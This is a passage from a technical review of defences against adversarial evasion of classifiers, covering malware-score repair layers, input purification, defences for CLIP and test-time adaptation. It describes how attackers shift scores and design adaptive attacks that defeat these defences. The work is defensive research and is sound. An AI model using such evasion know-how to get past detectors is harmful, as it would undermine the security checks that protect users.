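During the campaign, band B holds 60% of malicious files and 20% of clean ones, and band D holds 35% and 2%. These differences of 40 and 33 points add up to a distance of 0.73, which puts the ceiling on balanced accuracy at 86.5%. The layer reaches that ceiling. Before the attack, the distance was 0.80 and the ceiling 90%, which the original threshold reached. The campaign therefore lowered the old rule's balanced accuracy by 26 points but the ceiling by only 3.5. Most of the loss came from applying the wrong rule to scores that were still informative, and the layer recovers that part. Recovering the last 3.5 points requires information that the score does not contain.

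Attackers who can lower their files' scores further do more lasting harm. If every evading file moved from band B down to A, A would hold 62% of malicious files and 70% of clean ones. Only D would then hold a larger share of the malicious files than of the clean ones, and the ceiling would drop to 66.5%. When the two score distributions overlap this much, correcting the scores can't help much, however many labels the operator has.

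### Turbidity, pinch-down and inversion

Echauz and colleagues derived their method from a model with one input, which is also the score. Scores are equally likely anywhere between −10 and 10. To decide an input's true class, the model adds random noise to the score and calls the input malicious if the sum is positive. The noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, which makes the probability that an input is malicious 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). That probability passes ½ at zero, so a threshold of zero is the best possible rule. The average chance of an error is

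(1/10) ∫₀¹⁰ 1 / (1 + exp(s)) ds ≈ (ln 2) / 10 ≈ 0.069

and the accuracy is 0.93.

They call an input turbid if the detector misclassifies it and clear if it doesn't. Turbid inputs cluster around the threshold and quickly become rarer on both sides. The term covers natural errors as well as forced ones, because they doubt that anyone can measure an attacker's intent from the input. In their view, many published detectors of adversarial inputs do not measure intent either and may only be separating hard inputs from easy ones, since every successful attack is turbid but few ordinary test inputs are.

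Overriding decisions with such a detector can do harm. Suppose half of all inputs are turbid instead of 6.9%. The ratio of wrong to right decisions at every score is then 0.931 / 0.069 = 13.4 times its normal value of exp(−|s|). Wrong decisions outnumber right ones wherever |s| is below ln 13.4, or about 2.597, so the best response is to reverse every decision in that range.

In normal conditions, however, the interval holds 26% of all inputs, made up of 19.8% that the detector classifies correctly and 6.2% that it gets wrong. Reversing the decisions swaps those two figures, so accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.79. Echauz and colleagues call this ROC inversion, because part of the ROC curve bends the wrong way.

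During a campaign that actually makes half of all inputs turbid, the unrepaired detector is right only half the time. Its ROC curve dips to touch the diagonal that represents guessing, which the paper calls a pinch-down. The same reversal is now correct, because it fixes the decisions on 90% of the turbid inputs and spoils those on only 21% of the clear ones. The paper plots the repaired curve but gives no accuracy figure. Its densities imply about 84%, compared with 50% for the unrepaired detector and 93% in normal times.

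The right interval depends on the strength of the attack. If a share t of inputs is turbid, divided equally between the two kinds of error, the densities imply that the operator should reverse decisions wherever

|s| < ln(13.4 t / (1 − t))

This limit is zero at the normal 6.9%, about 1.2 at 20%, and 2.597 at 50%. An operator who used the widest of these intervals when only 10% of inputs were turbid would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%, so overestimating a campaign can reduce accuracy more than ignoring it would.

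Attackers can force one kind of error more than the other. In one of the paper's variants, clean inputs behave normally and 62.5% of malicious ones are turbid. The pinch then lies at a true-positive rate of 37.5% and a false-positive rate of about 7%, close to the 38% and 10% of the four-band campaign. Attackers who could also remove inputs could put the pinch anywhere, but Echauz and colleagues point out that these attackers would have to know every input's true class. They also report that the results stay qualitatively the same for imperfect detectors and high-dimensional inputs, but omit the calculations for lack of space.

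### Preparing corrections before an attack

Waiting for labels delays the repair, so Echauz and colleagues propose calculating corrections in advance. The operator takes the scores of inputs that the detector is known to get wrong and simulates campaigns by mixing them with ordinary data in different proportions. The operator then calculates a function r(s) for each mixture and stores it in a lookup table. When a real campaign begins, the operator only has to look up the function for the most similar simulated campaign.

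Out of every 100 malicious files, the detector normally misses 2 in band A and 8 in band B. In a simulated campaign of 100 malicious files, it misses 62, which the same proportions divide into about 12 in A and 50 in B. The 38 it still catches divide into about 8 in C and 30 in D, also in their normal proportions. With the usual clean files included, r is 15% in A, 71% in B, 51% in C and 94% in D.

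The prepared function gets the order right, so its AUC is 0.904, the same as that of a function fitted to the real campaign. But it puts C just above ½, so a threshold of ½ flags C too, and balanced accuracy is 84% instead of 86.5%. This loss is small for a correction that needs only an estimate of the miss rate.

The simulation did well because the invented attackers put most of their files where natural misses occurred. Real attackers may put theirs elsewhere, and a very accurate detector may make too few natural mistakes to base a simulation on. Neither of the paper's experiments tests the lookup table.

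### Tests on handwritten digits and malware

For the first experiment, Echauz and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, and a neural network that classified more than 99% of held-out images correctly. They reduced the task to two classes, "1" and "not 1". The score was half the difference between the network's output for 1 and its highest output for any other digit. Their regular sample contained 2,400 images, 240 of each digit, so "not 1" outnumbered "1" by nine to one. They used an established attack method to generate 2,400 forced false positives and 2,400 forced false negatives. The network made only two natural errors on the regular sample, both false positives, which were too few to show a distribution.

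The forced errors clustered around the threshold, as the theory predicts. To test inversion, the researchers reversed all decisions for scores between −1.6 and 1.6 on the regular images, and the false-positive rate rose almost tenfold. They then simulated a campaign in which half of all images were turbid. The smoothed densities crossed three times, and the ROC curve dipped without the layer; adding the layer raised it again. The researchers concede that curves built from so few images have steps too coarse to show the finer shapes that the theory predicts.

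The malware experiment used the deliberately weak detector because changes in its curve were easier to see. This detector is a neural network trained on half a million program files and meant for a device that scans USB drives in industrial plants. It was tested on 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files from the month after training. These files were also used to make 512 forced false positives and 524 forced false negatives, by altering files until the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence above 0.97.

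Adding the forced errors to the 855 natural ones brought the total to 1,891 errors among 5,036 files. By these counts, the true-positive rate at the detector's usual threshold fell from 75% to 60% and the false-positive rate rose from 18% to 35%. Balanced accuracy dropped from 79% to 62%.

The rest of the ROC curve degraded more. The forced errors all scored below −4 or above 4, so even a strict threshold flagged many clean files that had been altered to score high. The whole curve fell to around the diagonal. The function r crossed ½ four times, and applying it brought the curve back to what the paper calls a "gracefully degraded" state. Both experiments therefore show partial recovery, but the paper presents the repaired results only as curves, with no AUC or error rates to compare.

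Echauz and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test scores. They appear to have fitted the densities and drawn the repaired curves from the same files, which would favour the repair. The bias is probably modest, because the two smoothed densities are based on thousands of scores and depend little on any single file. It matters more that the researchers knew every label immediately and aimed their attacks only at the original detector, never at the detector with the layer in place.

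Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the method since. Older work without attackers gives some support for reversals on fresh data. *Repairing concavities in ROC curves* (2005) looked for score ranges to invert and tested the idea on 23 standard datasets. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, using two validation sets significantly improved results on more than half of the datasets and significantly worsened them on only one.

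### Late labels and unnoticed campaigns

The layer needs labels from both classes in the score ranges that the attack has changed. If one file in a hundred is malicious, a sample of 10,000 campaign files contains about 60 malicious files in band B and only 3 in band C, so the decision to pass C depends on those three. A team that investigates only flagged files would never label the files in B. A review by Ceschin, Botacin and Bifet lists delayed labels among the main challenges for machine learning in security.

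Monitoring without labels can miss a campaign. In the four-band example, the uncertain bands, B and C, normally hold 28% of all files. If half the files are malicious, the campaign raises that share to 45.5%, which is hard to overlook. If one file in a hundred is malicious, the share rises only to 28.35%. That is 35 extra files in 10,000, less than the chance variation of about 45 between samples of that size. As Echauz and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of monitoring would have missed the high-confidence campaign in the malware experiment at any volume, because that campaign's scores never came near the threshold.

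Reversing decisions does not help against the "adversarial covariate shift" described earlier, even with prompt and plentiful labels, because the posterior at each score has not changed and so there are no decisions to reverse.

### When attackers respond to the repair

Defenders also have to remove the layer when the campaign ends. If it stays on, the rule "flag B and D" catches 8 + 70 = 78% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 22%, whereas the original rule would catch 90% at 10%.

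Attackers can create a similar mismatch on purpose. Suppose they learn that files in B now raise an alarm and shift most of their files up into C, so that B holds 3% of malicious files and C holds 60%. The repaired detector then catches 3 + 35 = 38% of malicious files, whereas the original rule would have caught 95%. Attackers may find this move easier than the first one, since their files can now receive higher, more suspicious scores and still get through. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three rules in each situation.

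| Flagged bands | Normal times | Evading files in B | Evading files in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D (original rule) | 90% | 64% | 92.5% |
| B, D (reversal) | 78% | 86.5% | 58% |
| B, C, D (lower threshold) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold comes within 2.5 points of the reversal during the original campaign and does equally well if the attackers switch to C. However, it has a false-positive rate of 30%, and attackers can still defeat it by pushing files down into A.

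The reversal performs worse when labels arrive late. If the attackers alternate between B and C and labels always arrive one move late, the operator flags B and D while the attackers' files are in C, then C and D while they are in B. Balanced accuracy averages 61%, whereas keeping the original rule would average 78%. A reversal is therefore suited to use against attackers who cannot see which files get through, or who need longer to change their files than the operator needs to collect labels.

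Long before the layer, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this back-and-forth in *Adversarial Classification*. They treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email carries a penalty for the spammer. The spammer makes the changes with the smallest total penalty that get the email past the filter, but only if the gain exceeds that penalty. For every email it might receive, the filter then considers whether a spammer would have produced it by altering a different one. In their spam experiments, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. They also explain that methods for concept drift are not enough because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. The same criticism applies to a layer fitted to last week's attack.

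Anticipating the attacker avoids the wait for labels, but it requires knowledge that defenders rarely have. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer expects an unsuspecting filter. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) identifies these assumptions of common knowledge at several steps of the model. Dalvi and colleagues mostly analyse one move by each side. They prove that a pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart always exists in the special case where every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding such a pair is generally intractable.

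Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) studies attackers whose aims are not simply the opposite of the defender's. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) covers defenders who are unsure what the attacker stands to gain. It also allows classifiers that flag each input with some probability, so that attackers cannot be certain of any outcome. In the four-band example, choosing between the original rule and the reversal by coin toss gives a balanced accuracy of about 75%, whether the evading files are in B or C. Lowering the threshold gives a higher balanced accuracy of 84%, but its false-positive rate is 30% instead of 16%.

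### Whether complete hardening in advance is impossible

Echauz and colleagues present their layer as a response to a limit on all other defences. They write that their investigation suggests it is "mathematically impossible" to harden a model during training against every future one-off attack in its normal environment. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that universal hardening is impossible without some loss of accuracy in normal conditions. *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, a shorter conference version by Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, contains both statements, but neither paper proves a theorem to support them.

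The one-dimensional model shows that if a detector already makes the best possible decision at every score, overriding it can only add errors, which follows from the definition of the best decision. The fall from 0.93 to 0.79 is specific to a second detector tuned for an environment in which half of all inputs are turbid. If the second detector were tuned for normal conditions, where the original decision is never more likely to be wrong than right, it would never override anything and accuracy would stay at 0.93.

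The claim that this result extends to hardening is unsupported. In the theoretical model, the input and the score are the same number, so a defence can use only that number. A real file contains far more information than its score, and hardening changes how the classifier computes the score from the file. If altered files have features that are rare in ordinary ones, a classifier could learn to flag those features with little loss of performance in normal conditions.

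Echauz and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that if anyone could reliably detect error-inducing inputs, the developers would already have used that ability to improve the model. This argument assumes that training has already extracted everything useful from the data, including from kinds of altered files that the training set may never have contained. Protection against every possible future attack may still be impossible for other reasons. Only experiments with adversarial training can measure how much a given degree of hardening reduces normal accuracy.

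## Transforming inputs before they reach the classifier

An input repair changes a file or image to look more like the data the classifier handles well, and the unchanged classifier then scores the result. The repair can use everything in the input, including information that the score leaves out. If it removes what the attacker added, the input gets roughly the score it would have had without the attack. Most input repairs need no class labels, and an operator can switch them off as soon as an attack campaign ends. However, they add computing time for every input, including clean ones.

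Nearly all the evidence comes from images. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, a change that a person hardly notices. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right after an attack within this kind of limit, and it is close to zero for an ordinary network. Malware authors face no such limit, so these results may not carry over to malware.

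### Filtering out fine detail

A low-pass filter is the simplest input repair. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies for fine detail. The filter discards the patterns whose frequency lies outside a chosen radius. Neural networks rely on fine detail that people ignore, and many attacks alter it, so discarding it should remove much of the attack. The radius has to be small enough to remove the attack but large enough to keep the object recognizable.

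In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty choose the radius separately for each image. Their algorithm starts with a small radius and widens the filter in steps, calculating two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step. The first measures how similar the filtered image is to the unfiltered one. The second is the fraction of times the classifier gives the filtered image the same label as the unfiltered one, over ten runs that each switch off a random part of the network. They assume that the attack made the unfiltered image's label wrong, so a high fraction means that the attack has passed through the filter. The algorithm stops widening the filter when this fraction reaches the similarity score.

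The first label is usually right on a clean image, and the same rule would steer the classifier away from it, so DAD needs a detector to decide which images to filter. The researchers train one on a different dataset, using attacks they make themselves, and then adapt it to an unlabelled mixture of clean and attacked images from the classifier's own task. They don't need the classifier's training data, which its owner may be unwilling to release.

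In tests on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for measuring robustness, DAD's detector correctly identified 91.42% of attacked images and 99.96% of clean ones. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 37.37%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.07% to 93.05%. The filter would have reached 40.25% on attacked images with a perfect detector, but only 24.82% with a randomly chosen radius. In the same tests, five defences that do use training data had accuracies between 38.50% and 54.43% on attacked images and between 81% and 87% on clean ones.

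Each false alarm from the detector blurs a clean image. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) reduced this damage by replacing the detector's yes-or-no decision with its probability that the image is clean. Every image goes through the filter, with a minimum radius equal to the image's width times that probability. For an image 32 pixels wide, a probability of 90% gives a minimum radius of about 28, which leaves the image almost intact. A probability of 10% gives about 3, so the filter can remove nearly all the detail. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the change raised clean accuracy from 67.16% to 73.30% in the AutoAttack test, while accuracy on attacked images fell from 33.41% to 32.81%.

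Adapting the detector requires a batch of images from the campaign, and the procedure pushes the detector to label about half of them as attacked. Nayak and colleagues also tested batches with twice as many clean images as attacked ones. The detector performed well on CIFAR-10, but on CUB, under AutoAttack, it labelled 23% of the clean images as attacked. In a real campaign, only one image in a hundred might be attacked, and the push towards an even split could then do far more harm.

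The DAD++ paper also reports that its method beat an adversarially trained network under another standard attack, with accuracy of 48.51% versus 46.07% on attacked images and 91.5% versus 83.53% on clean ones. The comparison gives DAD++ an advantage because the attacks on it targeted the classifier without its filter, whereas any attack on an adversarially trained network has to overcome the defence, which is built into the weights. Two methods that fit a network separately to each image did much better in the same test, at 73.6% and 83.1%, but they took 64 and 38 minutes to process 200 images, while DAD++ took less than one minute.

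### Purifying with a generative model

Purification means altering an input before classification in order to remove an attacker's changes. A filter can only discard detail, but a generative model, which learns from clean examples what typical images look like, can also replace it. One such purifier, called ADP, appears in Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. It first adds random noise ξ to the image x, to drown out the attacker's small changes, and then moves the result step by step towards more typical images:

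x₀ = x + ξ, and xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ₋₁ s(xᵢ₋₁)

The function s, which a network learns from clean images, gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical, and α sets the size of each step. ADP does ten runs of ten steps each, with fresh noise for every run, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the runs.

ADP's developers reported a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together and measured 33.7%, about half the reported figure. The classifier alone scored 0%, so purification did help, but it made classification take 176 times as long.

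More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Su and Balogh (2025) write in *ATAC* that input purification often lowers clean accuracy and remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They base this on earlier research and did not test diffusion purifiers themselves.

### Matching distributions with optimal transport

Filters and purifiers usually treat each input separately, whereas optimal transport works on a whole batch. The aim is to move the distribution of recent inputs onto the distribution of older, familiar data at the lowest total cost. A cost function c defines the cost of moving a point from one place to another, often as the squared distance. A map is c-cyclically monotone if no exchange of destinations among any group of points would lower the total cost. Asadulaev, Shutov and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimalist Approach for Domain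 Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, call this the main geometric property of optimal transport maps.

For single numbers with squared cost, the property means that the map matches ranks. Take two inputs x₁ < x₂ and two destinations y₁ < y₂. Sending the smaller input to the larger destination, and the larger input to the smaller one, costs more than keeping them in order. The difference is

[(x₁ − y₂)² + (x₂ − y₁)²] − [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²] = 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

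which is always positive. Any pair in the wrong order would therefore be cheaper to swap, and the cheapest map sends the lowest input to the lowest destination, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on.

Suppose the familiar values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a faulty sensor turns each x into 2x + 1. The new values are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and matching ranks restores all four exactly. Now suppose an attacker instead lowers the 4 to 0 and changes nothing else. The batch contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and rank matching sends these to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The altered value is still the lowest, and the three unaltered values have each moved up by one.

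The same thing happens with a detector's scores. Rank matching never reverses their order, so it cannot improve the ROC curve. In the four-band campaign, it would amount to keeping the flagged share of files at its usual level, so it would give the results already calculated for that rule.

A similar difficulty arises for inputs with many features, which have no single ranking. Optimal transport pairs points that are close together, but Asadulaev and colleagues point out that close points do not always belong to the same class. A successful attack makes this worse by moving an image's internal features towards those of another class.

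They also prove that if an attack moves every example by no more than ε, half the smallest distance between any two examples, the map from the originals to the altered versions is c-cyclically monotone. Each original lies within ε of its own altered version and at least ε from every other altered version, so pairing them differently cannot lower the total cost. An operator who had both sets could use this to match them, but in a campaign the operator lacks the originals of the altered inputs. The result also doesn't cover larger changes. In the example, the smallest gap is 1, so ε is ½, but the attacker moved the 4 by four units.

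Asadulaev and colleagues use the result for domain adaptation. They take a few labelled examples from the new data and run an attack method in reverse, altering each example until the old classifier assigns it to its true class. The altered examples form an artificial dataset, called "source fiction", that replaces the classifier's original training data. They then fit a transport map from the labelled examples to their altered versions, apply it to the unlabelled new data, and use the old classifier to label the results. They do all of this on the network's internal features rather than on the pixels.

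With ten labelled examples (apparently per class), the method improved every transport algorithm tested. For the simplest one, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 86.3% when moving a classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, and from 45.6% to 73.9% when moving one from webcam pictures to shop pictures of the same kinds of object. Accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.0% when moving from handwritten digits to house numbers. The ordinary transport methods had the same labels, so the gains come from the artificial dataset. Fitting the maps took minutes, whereas methods that retrain a deep network can take hours.

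All of these tests involve ordinary domain shift rather than recovery from an attack. During a campaign, the operator would need correct labels for some of the altered inputs, and the map would stop fitting new inputs once the attackers changed their method.

### Comparing the changes each class would need

*Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, by Blau, Ganz and colleagues, introduces TETRA, a repair that uses a side effect of adversarial training. When researchers calculate which small change to a photograph would make an adversarially trained network more likely to classify it as a toucan, the change contains recognisable toucan features. For an ordinary network, the change looks like noise. TETRA alters the received image towards each class in turn and picks the class that needs the smallest alteration. If an attack has made the network classify a photograph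 of a cat as a horse, the photograph still looks like a cat, so only a small alteration should be needed to restore the correct classification.

For each class y, TETRA searches for the change δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), y) + (γ/2) ‖δ‖²

where L is small when the network f assigns the altered image to class y. The second term penalises large changes, and γ sets the balance between the two. TETRA then chooses the class with the smallest ‖δ‖. With ten classes and 30 steps for each, every image takes 300 rounds of calculation. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, so a faster version called FETRA tries only the 20 that the network ranks highest.

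Blau and colleagues applied both versions to networks that other researchers had already hardened. The table gives accuracy without and with the repair for one network per dataset. The attack in the last column limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, and these networks had not been trained against that kind of attack.

| Dataset and repair | Clean images | Attack type used in training | Other attack type |
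|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TETRA | 91.1% → 88.2% | 65.9% → 72.0% | 27.2% → 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100, TETRA | 69.2% → 59.8% | 36.9% → 44.7% | 17.2% → 37.0% |
| ImageNet, FETRA | 68.4% → 60.4% | 37.8% → 48.4% | 7.0% → 20.2% |

The gains are largest when the network had not been trained against the attack. Clean accuracy falls by eight or nine points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, more than most operators would accept in normal times, although the paper calls the loss slight.

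For these results, they ran AutoAttack on the network alone and applied the repair afterwards, so the attacks were not adapted to it. They did design one attack against FETRA, to push the true class out of the shortlist. It removed the true class from the top 20 for 2.5% more of the ImageNet pictures than a standard attack did. However, this tests only the shortlist, not the comparison between classes.

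### Nine defences measured again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine published defences that do extra computation for each input, usually by optimising the image or parts of the network. Their attackers knew everything about each defence except the random numbers it would draw. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. "Classifier alone" is the robust accuracy of the same model without the defence, and the last column shows how many times longer classification took with the defence.

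| Defence | Claimed | Measured | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier: makes the image look unaltered to a trained detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| HD: pushes the image away from all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| SODEF: adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Reversal: makes randomly altered views of the image agree in the network's features | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
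| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification: makes the predictions for two views agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Single-step purification with a jointly trained helper network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's intermediate values | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ADP: purifies with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

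The closed-loop row uses an easier limit of 2 steps per pixel instead of 8. Every claim was too high, and for four of the nine defences the measured figure was less than half the claimed or reproduced one.

The first four defences weakened an already hardened classifier. HD, for example, had a reported score of 65.70% but a measured score of 61.0%, below the 63.0% of the classifier alone. A defence that alters every image can push some correctly classified ones over a class boundary, especially those an attack has already brought close to it. Several of these figures come from 1,000 test images, so gaps of one or two points could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

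The anti-adversary defence could not have worked in principle, because it makes the classifier more confident in its first answer without changing that answer. This hides the information that some attacks rely on, so those attacks fail and the defence appears strong. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence. When Croce and colleagues altered images to attack the undefended classifier and then gave the same images to the defended version, accuracy fell to 63.7% for both.

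Most of the original papers had also attacked the classifier alone, and some had a problem with their testing tool, AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails to cause an error. It fails often on a hardened classifier, so many of the "attacked" images that the researchers passed to the defence were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, and 52.2% when the researchers passed on all the altered images, including those that had not fooled the classifier. In the paper on self-supervised purification, a crude one-step attack often did more damage than a longer one, which is a known sign of a faulty test.

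Defences can do better on a weak classifier. On house-number photographs, the AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. A test that attacked only the classifier had given 62.0%. But according to Croce and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training on the same data gives more than 40%, with no extra computation for each image.

The time column matters when a system is already busy handling an attack campaign. A server that normally classifies 1,000 images a second would manage about two with self-supervised purification. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) avoids this slowdown by changing only the network's last layer, once, before deployment.

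### Correcting image-text models

Newer repairs often protect models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million examples to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for captions such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the caption whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the image's. Su and Balogh measured that attacks changing each pixel by at most 4 steps reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 62.57% to 0.11%. Retraining such a large model is expensive, so repairs made at the time of use are attractive.

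Their own repair, ATAC, corrects the embedding rather than the pixels. It makes five extra views of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and compares their embeddings with the original's. Mirroring and rotation weaken many attacks, so the embeddings of an attacked image's views should all differ from the original's in much the same direction, while those of a clean image should differ in scattered directions. ATAC measures this agreement as the mean cosine between the five differences and their average, where 1 means identical directions. If the result exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding a long way along the average difference. Otherwise it changes nothing. The paper's formula moves the embedding away from the five views, but its explanation suggests a move towards them, so the printed sign may be a mistake.

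ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy on images altered by the standard attack and 60.20% on clean ones. The best earlier repair in the comparison, which adjusts CLIP's captions for each image, reached 33.05%. ATAC took 18 seconds to process 1,000 images, while CLIP alone took under 4 seconds and the caption method took more than 15 minutes.

A classifier should not do better on attacked images than on clean ones, so Su and Balogh suspected that the attack was revealing the correct class. The standard attack uses the true label to push an image away from its class, so the direction of the push contains information about that class, and ATAC can reverse the push. Their further tests on six datasets support this. When they let the attack change pixels by up to half the brightness range, ATAC's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.7%. It fell to 54.1% when the attack stopped at the first error, to 37.5% when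 the attack did not use the true label, and to 35.4% when the attack aimed for one specific wrong class. Much of the headline result therefore reflects a weakness of the attack that a real attacker could avoid.

The paper also tests two attacks designed with full knowledge of ATAC. On a partly different set of six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 76.67% under the standard attack. It dropped to 24.25% under an attack designed to avoid triggering the correction, and to 7.21% under one designed to trigger a wrong correction. A competing repair called TTC alters the image to move its embedding away from where the attack left it. Its accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.28% under its own worst-case attack. Attacking ATAC takes about four times as long as attacking TTC, which the paper counts as an advantage, but 0.65 seconds per image would not stop an attacker, who could prepare 1,000 images in eleven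 minutes.

The 7.21% looks less poor compared with the alternatives for CLIP. According to the paper, the best retrained version in the comparison averaged 7.6% on the same six datasets under the standard attack. Retraining had cut that version's clean accuracy to 34%, while CLIP with ATAC kept 57%.

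## Adapting the model to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation adjusts the deployed model to the inputs instead of altering the inputs. It uses no labels and usually none of the original training data. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, surveyed more than 400 papers and found that most methods address covariate shift. A typical case is a camera that suddenly has to work in fog.

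Evasion is also a covariate shift at the level of whole files, but it may be harder to adapt to than fog. Fog affects every picture, whereas attackers alter only some of the inputs and can choose their alterations to influence the adaptation itself.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest method works on the batch-normalisation layers that many image networks contain. Each layer of a network produces a set of channels, and each channel holds a number z for every input (for images, one for every position in the picture). A batch-normalisation layer rescales these numbers channel by channel:

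output = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the channel's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers the network learned in training. During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of examples. In ordinary use, it uses stored averages from the training data instead. If new inputs differ from the training data, the stored averages no longer fit them, and the next layer receives values outside its usual range.

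Re-estimation replaces the stored values with those of the current batch of n inputs:

μ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ and σ² = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − μ)²

This takes very little computing time and changes no learned weights, so the operator can return to the stored values at any moment.

In a channel with a stored mean of 0, a stored variance of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, a lighting change that adds 3 to every input's value raises the batch mean to 3 and leaves the variance at 1, so re-estimation removes the shift completely. If an attack adds 3 to only 20% of the inputs, the batch mean is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, the variance is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3² = 2.44, and the standard deviation is about 1.56. Unattacked inputs now centre on (0 − 0.6) / 1.56 = −0.38 instead of 0, and attacked ones on (3 − 0.6) / 1.56 = 1.54. Re-estimation therefore shifts the clean inputs without removing the attack. The gap between the groups narrows from 3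 to 1.92, but the spread within each group shrinks in the same proportion, so the groups overlap exactly as much as before.

A compromise is to mix the stored and new statistics. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, use a weight a that runs from 0 (stored values only) to 1 (batch values only). With the subscript s marking stored values, the mixture is

μ_mix = aμ + (1 − a)μₛ

σ²_mix = aσ² + (1 − a)σₛ² + a(1 − a)(μ − μₛ)²

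The table shows where the two groups end up in the one-channel example.

| Inputs shifted by 3 | Statistics | Centre of unshifted inputs | Centre of shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stored | – | 3 |
| All | Batch | – | 0 |
| All | Equal mix | – | 0.83 |
| 20% | Stored | 0 | 3 |
| 20% | Batch | −0.38 | 1.54 |
| 20% | Equal mix | −0.22 | 2.01 |

Mixing disturbs the clean inputs less during an attack but removes less of a genuine change in conditions.

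Re-estimation can also do harm without an attack, because it treats a change in class proportions as a shift in the inputs. Suppose a channel reads −1 for clean files and +1 for malicious ones, and half of the training files were malicious, so the stored mean is 0. In a live batch with one malicious file in a hundred, the mean is −0.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.2. Normalising with these new values moves clean files from −1 to −0.1, close to the old midpoint between the classes.

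Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, say that adapting batch-normalisation layers generally requires a large set of images from the same changed distribution, preferably spread over several classes. A web service that handles each request separately cannot supply such a set. Some detectors, such as the decision-tree model that Joyce and colleagues trained, have no batch-normalisation layers to adjust.

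### Making predictions more confident

Tent, a method that many later ones build on, re-estimates the statistics and then also adjusts γ and β. It has no labels to learn from, so it minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. With two classes, H is 0.69 when both have a probability of 50%, 0.50 when they have 20% and 80%, and zero when the model is certain. Tent usually takes one small step per batch in the direction that lowers the average entropy. A related method, pseudo-labelling, treats the model's own predictions as if they were true labels and trains on them.

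Both methods rely on the model's predictions being mostly right. Suppose the model gives an evading file a 40% probability of being malicious. The prediction's entropy would fall if that probability dropped below 40% or rose above 60%, so a small step that reduces entropy lowers the probability. Adapting to this file alone would therefore make the model more confident in its mistake. Other files in the batch may counteract this, but only if the model already classifies enough of them correctly.

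The early gains on ordinary image damage were substantial. Lim and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, snow and fog, to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at the most severe level. Their own method, TTN, uses labelled data from the original training set to set a separate mixing weight for each channel before deployment.

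| Images per batch | No adaptation | Re-estimation | Tent | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.3% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 26.3% | 25.6% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 18.0% |

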